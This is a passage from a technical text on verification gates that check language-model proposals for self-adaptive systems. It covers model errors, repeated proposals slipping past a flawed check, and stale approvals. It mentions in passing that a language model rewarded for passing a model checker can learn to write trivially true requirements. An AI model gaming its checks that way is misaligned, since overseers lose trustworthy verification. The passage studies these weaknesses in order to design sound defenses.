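The proof for the fallback is the strongest entry, although it too depends on the vehicle stopping when commanded. The evidence for the checker is probably the weakest. A year after the ENTRUST paper, Quatmann and Katoen published their example of a wrong result from PRISM. The example doesn't show that any result for the vehicle was wrong, but engineers who learn of such an error can use the assurance case to find which claims depend on the checker and repeat those calculations with a sound method.

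Calinescu and colleagues tested ENTRUST on two simulated systems, the vehicle and a currency-trading service, and neither used a language model. The controller checked every configuration itself, which took less than two seconds. If a language model proposed the configurations instead, the assurance case would need the same PRISM results for each accepted configuration, but it would not need evidence about the language model.

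## When the model behind the check is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the Markov model is accurate, and the check can't detect errors in the model because it computes every result from that model. At the street fair in L'Aquila, for example, some network patterns that passed the check by the PRISM model checker later broke the traffic limits, and wrong forecasts were one likely reason.

### How a model goes wrong

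The simplest error is a poor estimate. In the provider example, three attempts pass the check as long as provider A succeeds with probability at least 0.829 per attempt. The monitor reports 0.9, but that estimate may come from only 100 calls. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) points out that probabilistic model checkers normally take a single number for each uncertain parameter, and that the calculation can magnify an error in it. If A's true rate is 0.8 instead of 0.9, a request is eight times as likely to fail, with probability 0.008 instead of 0.001.

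Drift causes the same error later. If the estimate was right last month but A's rate has since fallen to 0.8, the gate keeps approving three attempts until the monitor's estimate reflects the drop.

A model can also lack a state. In the PRISM template, a request is open, succeeded or failed. If A starts to block customers who retry too quickly, the template cannot represent a blocked customer correctly with any value of *p*.

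The hardest error to notice is a wrong structure. The template assumes that attempts fail independently. Suppose instead that A is completely down 5 percent of the time and succeeds with probability 0.947 otherwise. About 90 percent of first attempts still succeed, so a monitor that measures first attempts reports the same 0.9 as before. But retrying during an outage is useless, and three attempts succeed with probability

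0.95 × (1 − 0.053³) ≈ 0.950,

not 0.999. More measurements of first attempts would only make the gate more confident in the wrong answer. A monitor that counted second attempts separately would find the error quickly, because they would succeed only 47 percent of the time.

### Checking a range of probabilities

A gate can allow for a poor estimate by checking every value that the data make plausible. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a common approximation for success rates, gives these results for three attempts with provider A:

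| Successful calls | Interval for one attempt | Resulting interval for three attempts | At least 0.995? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 | 0.826 to 0.945 | 0.9947 to 0.9998 | not established |
| 99 of 110 | 0.830 to 0.943 | 0.9951 to 0.9998 | yes |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.880 to 0.917 | 0.9983 to 0.9994 | yes |

The observed rate is 90 percent in every row. With 100 calls, the gate must withhold approval, although the configuration is probably fine. Ten more calls with nine successes would be enough for approval. However, a gate that recalculates after every call and approves at the first favourable interval has a higher error rate than its 95 percent intervals imply, for the same reason as the statistical model checkers that stop sampling early.

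In this example, the worst case is simply the lower end of the interval. A larger model needs an algorithm, which treats the unknown probabilities as an opponent's choice:

*x*ₛ = min over allowed probabilities *P* of Σₜ *P*(*s*, *t*) × *x*ₜ

To find the minimum, the algorithm gives each next state its lowest allowed probability and then hands out the rest, starting with the worst state. Suppose the probability that a call succeeds is 0.85 to 0.95, that it meets a temporary error is 0.04 to 0.10, and that it meets a permanent error is 0.01 to 0.06. The lowest values add up to 0.90, which leaves 0.10. The permanent error gets 0.05 of this, which takes it to its maximum, and the temporary error gets the other 0.05. The worst case is therefore 0.85 for success, 0.09 for a temporary error and 0.06 for a permanent error.

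This method is conservative because the opponent can choose new probabilities in every state. A robot's chance of slipping sideways might be a single unknown number, but the calculation can set it high next to an obstacle and low where a slip would help. The bound is still valid, but the gate may reject a good controller.

When a model contains several unknown probabilities, each interval also needs a higher confidence level. With ten unknown probabilities and a 95 percent interval for each, the chance that all ten intervals contain the true values may be as low as 50 percent. Using 99.5 percent intervals would raise that chance to at least 95 percent.

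### Learning while the system runs

Confidence intervals use only the recorded data. Bayesian methods combine the data with what engineers believed beforehand. In the version that Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe, the engineer supplies a best guess *p*₀ and a number *n*₀, which is how many observations the guess is worth. After *k* successes in *n* calls, the new estimate is

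(*n*₀ × *p*₀ + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*).

Suppose the guess was 0.9, A's true rate has dropped to 0.8, and 80 of the next 100 calls succeed. If the guess counts as 10 observations, the new estimate is 89/110 ≈ 0.809, and the gate rejects three attempts. If it counts as 200 observations, the estimate is 260/300 ≈ 0.867, and three attempts still pass. The method also gives a full probability distribution for A's rate, so a gate could require, for example, 95 percent confidence that the rate is at least 0.829. That wouldn't help here, because the calculated confidence is about 97 percent when the guess counts as 200 observations.

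Old data slow the monitor down in the same way. If it has counted 900 successes in 1,000 calls when A's rate drops to 0.8, the overall average takes about 2,450 more calls to fall below 0.829. During that time, about 16 requests fail, but the requirement permits only about 10. A gate that uses the lower end of the Wilson interval would withdraw its approval after about 1,240 calls.

Using only the latest 200 calls is much faster, since the average then falls below 0.829 after about 140 calls. But 200 calls give a wide interval, and a healthy provider with a true rate of 0.9 would fail to clear the threshold about a fifth of the time. Gerasimou and Zhao cite two refinements: gradually giving old observations less weight, and detecting when a rate changed. With the second, the monitor can keep its long record while A is stable and discard it after a change.

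### Events that have never happened

A provider call takes a moment, so data accumulate quickly. But a robot may never have failed catastrophically, in which case the estimate of its failure rate depends almost entirely on the engineer's guess. Zhao and colleagues ask the engineer to state only how likely the failure rate is to lie in certain ranges. Their method then calculates the lowest and highest estimates that any belief consistent with this statement could give.

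For example, an engineer might be 90 percent sure that an underwater robot fails at most once in 10,000 hours and have no opinion about the other 10 percent. After 100 hours without a failure, the estimated failure rate could be as low as zero or as high as about one in 2,000 hours. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the upper limit falls to about one in 7,200 hours. These figures come from applying the method's formula to invented beliefs. A model checker can use the limits to compute an interval for the probability that the mission succeeds. The limits apply to the average of the engineer's updated belief, so the true failure rate can still be higher. They also depend on the original 90 percent, and may be wrong if it is.

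### Working backwards from the whole system

Engineers often know how well a whole system performs but not how likely each step is to succeed. A web shop may have recorded that 999 in 1,000 requests succeed within three attempts, without logging the individual attempts. If the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, each succeeds with probability 0.9, because the probability that all three fail is 0.1³ = 0.001.

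Gerasimou and Zhao do this for larger models. One of their examples is a fruit-picking robot that positions itself correctly with probability 0.9. If it then fails to pick the fruit, it either repositions itself and tries again or gives up. Suppose a pick fails with probability 0.3, and experts know from 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time. The equations then imply that it tries again after about 79 percent of failed picks. From this, one can compute unrecorded quantities, such as the energy used per mission.

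The actual method works with probability distributions instead of single numbers. An evolutionary algorithm searches for distributions of the unknown probabilities that reproduce the experts' knowledge as closely as possible. In a controlled test with one unknown probability, the average results differed from the correct values by less than 0.004.

The method supplies the initial guess before the system runs, and other Bayesian methods then update it from run-time data. Gerasimou and Zhao acknowledge that several combinations of probabilities may fit the same observations equally well, and that the results are sound only if the experts' knowledge and the structure of the model are correct. In the outage example, the backward calculation would conclude from a success rate of 0.95 for three attempts that each attempt succeeds with probability 0.63, when first attempts actually succeed with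 probability 0.9.

### Repair after a mistake

Two papers from the 2026 SEAMS conference deal with model errors in running systems, though neither uses a language model. *Verify, Augment, Improve* (Benecchi, Cardone and colleagues, 2026) addresses the common case where an accurate check is too slow to use during adaptation. In its example, a hospital robot escorts patients and carries equipment for a doctor, and the mission must succeed with probability above 0.9. A fast statistical model, trained on 500 examples, predicts this probability from factors such as the robot's battery charge and the patient's health. The planner then searches for settings where the predicted probability is above 0.9.

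The system carries out the chosen settings immediately. In the background, a slower reference model then recalculates the probability. If the fast model was wrong to approve the settings, a repair begins:

1. A program determines which inputs influenced the wrong prediction most.
2. It generates 50 new examples close to the failure and varies those inputs the most.
3. The reference model calculates the correct probability for each example.
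4. The fast model trains again on the old and new examples together.

Benecchi and colleagues tested two versions of the repair on 100 adaptation requests. With a statistical model checker as the reference, repairs raised the share of adaptations that met the requirement by an average of 10.88 percentage points. With a less accurate reference, a second statistical model trained on 1,000 examples, the gain was 6.89 points. Choosing the new examples at random near the failure worked almost as well as the more elaborate selection (gains of 10.0 and 11.33 points, respectively, with the model checker), so most of the benefit came from having more data near the failure.

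The improvement is useful, but a gain of 11 points would still leave nearly four in ten adaptations failing, since adaptation had failed for 50 of the 100 requests before the repairs. Benecchi and colleagues measured the gain on the same requests that had revealed the errors, so new requests might benefit less. The system also detects each mistake only after acting on it.

A gate could instead run the reference model before execution. The model checker took 16.45 seconds per run on average, about twice as long as a round of reasoning in POLARIS. That is acceptable for many planned changes, but not for emergencies. Labelling 50 new examples one after another would take almost 14 minutes, so the repair should run in the background. This all assumes that the reference model matches the real system, and Benecchi and colleagues leave errors in that model to other methods.

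### Situations outside the design range

*Formally Guaranteed Control Adaptation for ODD-Resilient Autonomous Systems* (Vázquez, Imrie and colleagues, 2026) considers an autonomous ship that meets conditions it wasn't designed for, such as unusually fast vessels nearby. The paper's Markov model describes the ship's surroundings as a set of situations. In a simple version, each situation combines the number of nearby vessels of each of two types (none, low or high) with the time to a possible collision (short or long), which gives 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 situations. Further states represent failures.

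While the ship sails, the monitor updates the probabilities of moving between situations. PRISM then checks the requirements from the current situation. If a requirement fails, the system calculates how far each situation falls short. For example, a situation with a success probability of 0.85 against a requirement of 0.96 gets a score of 0.11. The system blocks the situation with the highest score by removing all its outgoing transitions from the model, which represents stopping the ship there. It then repeats the check, and may block up to four situations in total.

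In 20 simulated variants, random changes to the transition probabilities caused violations. Blocking certain situations made the system meet its requirements again in 14 of them. In the other six, the system found no safe controller, but it could detect this and should then switch to a fallback.

These results provide little evidence about safety at sea. The requirements allowed the probability of a near-collision within the next 50 situations to be almost 0.95. Blocking a situation improves the computed result partly because the model leaves out collisions after the ship has stopped, although a real ship that stops in heavy traffic may still be hit. The disturbances changed only the probabilities of moving between known situations. If the ship meets something that no combination of the listed features describes, someone still has to add a state.

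### Why repeated proposals make errors worse

An error in the Markov model matters less if the proposals are unrelated to it. But a language model that receives the gate's verdicts will keep changing its proposal until one passes, and a proposal can pass because it falls in an area where the Markov model is too optimistic.

Suppose the language model can choose among 20 new providers, all with a true success rate of 0.8, so none is good enough. The monitor has tested each with 100 calls. Each provider has a 0.27 probability of reaching an estimate of at least 0.83 by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 99.8 percent. The language model will find one that passes if it proposes the provider with the highest estimate, even without malicious intent. If the gate instead uses the lower end of the Wilson interval, a provider needs 91 successes to pass, and the chance that at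 least one of the 20 passes falls to about 5 percent.

Sampled checks can pass a bad proposal even when the Markov model is perfect. If each bad proposal has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes reaches 64 percent after 20 independent tries. Retesting every accepted proposal with fresh samples would reduce this to about 5 percent. But if both tests use the same wrong model, the second repeats the model's error.

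The number of failed tries is itself a warning. Let *α* be the share of the language model's proposals that are good, and *ε* the probability that the gate passes a bad one. If the gate never rejects a good proposal, the share of false passes among all passes is

(1 − *α*) × *ε* / (*α* + (1 − *α*) × *ε*).

Suppose the check passes every good proposal and 5 percent of bad ones (*ε* = 0.05). About 10 percent of the proposals that pass are then bad if 30 percent of all proposals are good, and 49 percent are bad if only 5 percent of all proposals are good. A long run of rejections suggests that good proposals are rare in the current situation, so a proposal that passes after many rejections deserves more suspicion than one that passes on the first try.

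Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured this effect on mathematics problems. They grouped problems by how many answers a language model had to produce before an automatic checker had accepted and rejected at least one each. Human experts then reviewed accepted answers and judged 28 percent of them wrong when two attempts had been enough, 35 percent after three or four, and 49 percent after five to eight. Language models that reviewed the same answers found only about a quarter to a half as many errors. These percentages don't apply to a verification gate, because the checker was much less reliable than a probabilistic model checker with an accurate model, but the reason for the increase still applies.

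Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, reached a similar conclusion for programs that had to pass incomplete tests. They found that more attempts can't reduce the probability that a passing program is wrong, and that the best number of attempts was often below ten after accounting for the harm from such programs. This is a reason for a self-adaptive system with a verified fallback to use it after only a few failed attempts.

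### When a language model also writes the model

Using a language model to build a Markov model could reduce the expert work involved, but the result may misrepresent the software. *Formal Modeling in Software Engineering with LLMs* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 34 studies of language models that write formal or semi-formal models of software. The language models generally wrote valid syntax and repaired errors well, but they often got the meaning wrong. Only one of the studies had them generate Markov decision processes.

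In *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications*, Saccon, De Martini and colleagues (2025) describe in ordinary language a scene involving people and robots. A language model turns the description into logical rules, which specify the initial state, the possible actions and the rewards. An ordinary program then finds all reachable states, and the model checker Storm computes the best strategy.

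Two steps in this process could cause errors in a gate. When one outcome of an action can lead to several states, the program divides that outcome's probability equally among them, which is a guess. The language model also sorts conditions into those a robot must never violate and those that are merely desirable. If it put avoiding workers in the wrong category, Storm would correctly optimise the wrong goal. Saccon and colleagues therefore have a person check the rules and fix mistakes.

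A proof about a model reveals very little about the software if the two behave very differently, even when the model looks plausible. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked language models to describe real software in TLA+, a formal language without probabilities, and compared each description with logs of the software's actual behaviour. For a small lock of 213 lines, the descriptions matched 80 to 100 percent of the logged types of action. For Etcd Raft, which keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, the best description matched 15 percent, although it had perfect syntax and satisfied 92 percent of the properties that the real software should have.

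These were language models from mid-2025, and current ones would probably do much better. Comparing the Markov model with logs remains useful whoever writes it. If the system has ever moved from one state to another and the model gives that move a probability of zero, the model is wrong. Logged frequencies can also be compared with the model's predictions. In the outage example, the model predicts that one request in a thousand will fail, but about 50 in a thousand do. Logs can't reveal a state that the system hasn't reached yet.

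Cheng and colleagues also noticed that language models sometimes imitated well-known textbook models and left out details of the actual system. The independent retries in the provider template are one such textbook model. A language model that wrote the template could easily leave out the outages. If the same language model also proposed configurations, it would probably favour more retries for the same reason, and the check would confirm the mistake.

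An even simpler failure is possible if the language model writes the requirements. *TLA-Prover* (2026) gives the example of a property defined as "true", which passes the model checker for every system. A language model rewarded for passing the check can learn to write such properties.

If a language model writes the Markov model or the requirements, the guarantee depends on how reliable that language model is. Engineers can finish and review the Markov model before any proposals arrive, so that nobody can adjust it to make a particular proposal pass. They can also test the gate with configurations they know to be bad. In the provider example, the gate should reject a single attempt with provider A, which fails one time in ten. If the gate accepts it, something is wrong with the Markov model or the requirements. But this test would not have revealed the outages, because the faulty template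 also rejects a single attempt.

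## When the system changes between the check and the execution

A verification gate checks a proposal against measurements that are slightly old. Suppose a web shop runs on three servers and receives 50 requests per second. To save money, the language model proposes shutting one server down, and the gate calculates that two servers can handle the load. By the time the command goes out, traffic has risen to 80 requests per second, which is more than two servers can handle. The approval is out of date even though the Markov model and the calculation were correct.

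Security researchers call this gap *time of check to time of use*. In the classic case, a program checks that it may open a file, and an attacker swaps the file before the program opens it. In a self-adaptive system, ordinary traffic changes quickly enough to cause the same problem without an attacker.

An approval is as old as the measurements it is based on, so its age includes the time the language model spends on the proposal (1 to 45 seconds in the Karlsruhe experiments) as well as the time for the check. Rejections can add to this age. If a slow model needs seven tries and uses the same measurements throughout, the approved proposal may rest on data that are five minutes old. Taking new measurements for each try avoids most of this increase.

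### How often approvals expire

Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, measured the problem in five simulated systems. DeltaIoT is a sensor network, SimTune adjusts a simulator for cloud workloads, mRUBiS is an online marketplace that repairs its own components, SWITCH changes between object-detection models as the load varies, and Simdex assigns jobs to workers.

The study replays recorded runs. A checker evaluates each proposed action in the state at the time of the proposal and again in the state a few steps later. The checker is a threshold test that compares a measurement with a limit, such as a packet loss of at most 0.10 on DeltaIoT. It doesn't compute probabilities from a Markov model, and the replay doesn't simulate how the system would have developed if the action had come later.

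The main results use a delay of eight control steps. The length of a step differs across the five systems, so the delay in real time does too. If a step lasts 0.25 seconds, for example, the delay is 2 seconds.

After eight steps, the verdict had changed for 5.3 percent of all proposals on Simdex and 48.4 percent on DeltaIoT, with the other systems in between. On DeltaIoT and SimTune, the rate was already near 48 percent after one step, close to the 50 percent that tossing a coin for each verdict would give, so cutting the delay from eight steps to one would hardly help. On mRUBiS, the rate rose from 16.5 percent after one step to 32.7 percent after eight, so a faster check should make a real difference.

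These figures include rejections that would have become approvals. In those cases the system misses an opportunity but suffers no direct harm, so Shraga and colleagues also measured how often a correct approval expired, meaning that the action was acceptable at the check but not eight steps later. This happened to between 3.4 and 24.7 percent of correct approvals, depending on the system. The expiry rates come from separate runs, so they are not a subset of the percentages above.

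### Language models as judges

The study mainly concerns systems in which a second language model approves or rejects the proposals. It tested four such judges: Claude Haiku, GPT-4o mini and two very small open models. Each judge received the current state, the proposed action and the rule. On DeltaIoT, between 11.5 and 36.8 percent of a judge's approvals were invalid eight steps later.

That range counts both approvals that were wrong from the start and approvals that expired before execution. Suppose one judge approves 100 proposals, of which 5 are wrong from the start and 15 others expire, while a second judge approves 100, of which 20 are wrong from the start and none expire. If the wrong approvals stay wrong, both judges have a rate of 20 percent, but only the first would benefit much from a shorter delay. Shraga and colleagues did not measure how accurate the judges were at the time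 of the check, so the share due to delay is unknown.

The rule in this test was a comparison with a limit, which ordinary code can do instantly and without error. A language model is a better candidate for criteria that nobody can write as a formula, such as whether a message to customers is polite. Even then, it adds another slow call between the measurement and the execution, and it can't replace the sound checker that the guarantee requires.

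### An expiry time for each approval

Shraga and colleagues propose that every approval should come with a rule for when it expires and a fallback for when it does. Their Freshness-Bounded Shield estimates how many steps an approval will last:

validity = distance to the limit / recent movement per step

Suppose packet loss is 0.06, the limit is 0.10, and packet loss has recently moved by 0.004 per step. The distance to the limit is 0.04, so the approval is valid for 0.04 / 0.004 = 10 steps. If the delay is eight steps, the action may go ahead. If packet loss has instead been moving by 0.006 per step, the approval is valid for 6.7 steps, which the shield rounds down to 6. This is shorter than the delay, so the shield refuses the action and the system uses its fallback.

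The recent movement is a running average. At each step, the shield takes 90 percent of the old average and adds 10 percent of the size of the latest change. It also caps how long an approval stays valid, since a measurement that happens to stay constant for a while would otherwise make the approval last almost indefinitely.

| System | Expired approvals without the shield | Expired approvals with the shield |
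|---|---|---|
| DeltaIoT | 24.0% | 0.0% |
| SimTune | 24.7% | 0.0% |
| mRUBiS | 13.8% | 1.8% |
| SWITCH | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| Simdex | 3.4% | 0.6% |

In these runs, the approvals came from the threshold test itself, which isolates the effect of the delay. Shraga and colleagues leave testing the shield with a language-model judge to future work.

A shield that refused every change would also have an expiry rate of zero, so performance matters too. On DeltaIoT, the average reward was −960 both with and without the shield, where higher is better. A simpler version that used only the distance to the limit also prevented every expiry, but its average reward was −1,050. Refusing all approvals beyond a fixed age gave −1,200. The study did not measure performance on the other four systems, so the shield's effect on performance there is unknown.

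The formula is a heuristic. It would be a guarantee if the divisor were the largest possible movement per step, because the measurement could then never reach the limit sooner than the formula predicts. Since engineers rarely know that maximum, the shield uses the recent average, which lags behind sudden changes. Suppose the average is 0.004 when interference begins and packet loss starts to rise by 0.012 per step. After the first such step, packet loss is 0.052, and the new average is

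0.9 × 0.004 + 0.1 × 0.012 = 0.0048.

The calculated validity period is 0.048 / 0.0048 = 10 steps, so the shield allows a delay of eight steps. But packet loss exceeds the limit after five steps and has reached 0.148 by the time the system acts.

The formula also ignores whether packet loss is rising or falling, so it may refuse an action while packet loss is quickly improving. More seriously, it uses only the state of the system, not the proposed action. Once packet loss is above 0.10, the shield refuses every action, including one that would bring it back down, and the fallback has to repair the system alone.

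### Formulas prepared in advance

A faster check shortens the delay. When the formal model is small, the check is already quick compared with the language model. Calinescu and colleagues needed less than 10 milliseconds to check one configuration of their underwater vehicle and less than 30 for the currency-trading service. Checking time becomes a problem when the formal model is large or when the system compares hundreds of configurations.

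*Parametric model checking* does most of the work before the system runs. It leaves the uncertain probabilities as letters and derives a formula for each requirement. For provider A with three attempts, where *p* is the success rate per attempt and *c* is the price, the formulas are

success probability = 1 − (1 − *p*)³

expected cost = *c* × (1 + (1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)²).

At run time, the gate only inserts the latest measurements. With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 1, it gets 0.999 and 1.11 cents, the same values the full calculation gives.

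In *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time*, Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi derive formulas in advance and evaluate them at run time. They compared this approach with two model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, on 128 random Markov chains with 50 to 500 states. The model checkers took longer as the chains grew, whereas the time to evaluate a formula stayed almost constant and was orders of magnitude shorter. Such formulas are also useful wherever a program needs many results from one model. Gerasimou and Zhao, for example, use them to search for unknown transition probabilities.

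Deriving the formulas can take much longer than an ordinary check, especially with many unknown parameters. In *Software Performability Analysis Using Fast Parametric Model Checking*, Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2022) tried to derive 186 formulas, with a limit of one hour each, for three systems. PRISM finished 55 and Storm finished 92. Their method, which splits the model into fragments and derives a short formula for each, finished all 186, and the slowest took about 22 minutes.

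Long formulas are also slow to evaluate, which defeats their purpose. For one property of the currency-trading service, Storm's formula took more than 7,500 seconds to evaluate, while the formulas from the fragments took 16 milliseconds. Engineers should time the finished formula before they rely on it at run time.

A formula covers only the changes that someone foresaw. Filieri and colleagues assume that only a few parameters will vary and that engineers can name them. The formula above can handle a new price for provider A or a new provider that works in the same way. But if the language model proposes sending a request to two providers at once, the structure of the Markov model changes, and the gate needs a new formula or a full check. Language models are attractive partly because they can propose changes that nobody foresaw, but a gate that relies on formulas will be slowest to check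 those changes.

### Reusing earlier results

*Incremental* checking can handle some changes in structure. It keeps the model from the last check and rebuilds only the affected part. In the PRISM template for the provider example, raising the number of attempts from two to three doesn't affect the first attempt. The checker has to revise what happens after a failed second attempt and add a third attempt.

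Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues tested this with Markov decision processes in *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*. Their program also starts its search for the best or worst strategy from the one it found last time. In one series of checks, model-building time fell from 429.5 to 44.3 seconds. The gains in solving the models were smaller and less reliable. At best, solving time fell from 9,334 to 4,218 seconds over a whole series, but in another series the incremental method was slightly slower than starting again.

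A cache stores earlier results so that the system doesn't have to repeat the same calculation. In *Efficient Runtime Quantitative Verification Using Caching, Lookahead and Nearly-Optimal Reconfiguration*, Gerasimou, Calinescu and Banks combine a cache with *lookahead*, which checks configurations that the system is likely to need soon. Calinescu and colleagues report that, for a version of the underwater vehicle, these two techniques made choosing a new configuration more than ten times faster in many scenarios. The techniques need extra memory, and lookahead also needs extra computation that may turn out to be useless.

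Measured values rarely repeat exactly, so a cache works better if the gate rounds them first. But rounding to the nearest value can produce a wrong approval. If provider A's success rate is 0.8286, at least one of three attempts succeeds with probability 0.99496, just below the required 0.995. Rounding the rate to 0.83 raises the computed probability to 0.99509, and the configuration passes. The gate should therefore round in the unfavourable direction, here down to 0.82.

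Another option is to calculate all the results before release. Korn, Chrszon and colleagues do this in *Effectiveness of pre-computed knowledge in self-adaptation* for a database server that can change the number and speed of its processors. For each configuration, state and workload pattern, PRISM computes the expected energy use and the probability that the server will not drop a task in the next few time steps. At run time, the system looks up the configurations that are reliable enough and picks the one with the lowest expected energy use. The table of results grows quickly with the number of states, and it covers only a short period because analysing a whole day would take too long.

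In the provider example, an engineer can store one number instead of the table, the minimum success rate of 0.829 for three attempts with A. The gate can then compare the measured rate with that limit. This comparison has the same form as the threshold tests in the study by Shraga and colleagues, so their validity formula would also apply to it.

### Checking again just before execution

A fast check can run twice, once when the proposal arrives and again immediately before the system acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar safeguard for language models that operate a web browser. While the model decides what to click, an advertisement may appear over the button. The program records relevant changes to the page during this time and cancels the click if it finds any.

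The test of the safeguard used one agent on 14 tasks, with ten runs of each. The agent acted on an outdated page in all 14 tasks without the safeguard and in none with it. A warning in the prompt made no difference. The safeguard reduced the gap between check and action from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and added less than 0.05 seconds per step. A small gap remains because the browser carries out the last check and the click as separate commands.

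The gate should repeat its calculation with the latest measurements rather than cancel after any change, which would be too strict for most self-adaptive systems because their traffic and response times vary constantly. The remaining gap is then about as long as the calculation. It can be a few milliseconds with a prepared formula, but the model checker for the hospital robot took about 16 seconds per run, so the second check would itself be out of date when it finished.

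Even a perfect check at the last moment isn't enough for changes that take effect slowly. In *Improving the Decision-Making Process of Self-Adaptive Systems by Accounting for Tactic Volatility* (2020), for example, adding a server can take several minutes. The approval has to remain valid until the server is ready, and preferably for some time afterwards.

### Checking a period of time

For slow changes, the gate can check a forecast of the coming minutes. Suppose provider A's success rate is 0.86 and has been falling by 0.004 per minute. The gate can forecast A's rate and insert it into the prepared formula. The rate is 0.832 after seven minutes, which passes, and 0.828 after eight, which fails. Applying the validity formula directly to the success probability for three attempts would overestimate how long the approval is valid. That probability is now 0.99726, which is 0.00226 above the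 requirement, and it fell by about 0.00023 in the last minute, so the result would be nine minutes. This is too long because each further drop in A's rate lowers the probability by more than the last.

*PRESTO* (Fang, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to predict when a fruit-picking robot will stop meeting its requirements as its parts wear out. It uses a statistical method to extend each parameter's recent trend over the next 240 minutes, then inserts the forecasts into formulas from Storm. A complete run took less than a second.

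In 3,000 simulated cases, the program neither missed a violation within the 240 minutes nor predicted one that didn't occur. The predicted times were right on average, but their errors had a standard deviation of between 8 and 11 minutes, depending on the requirement. In the case that Fang, Paterson and colleagues describe in detail, both predictions were late. The robot broke one requirement after 89 minutes instead of the predicted 97, and another after 105 instead of 115. A gate would therefore need a safety margin. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 11.4 minutes, subtracting 19 minutes from each prediction puts about 95 percent of them before the actual violation.

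Conditions in the main test were favourable because every parameter either stayed constant or moved steadily in one direction. With random noise, violations tended to come earlier than predicted, since a brief spike can break a requirement before the trend does. If a provider failed suddenly, there would be no trend from which to predict the failure.

If engineers know the fastest a parameter can change, the gate can check the worst value it could reach while the approval lasts, and doesn't need a forecast. Suppose provider A's rate can never fall by more than 0.004 per minute and the approval must last eight minutes. At a current rate of 0.88, the worst case is 0.848, and the gate approves three attempts. At 0.86, the worst case is 0.828, so the gate refuses three attempts, even if the rate then stays at 0.86.
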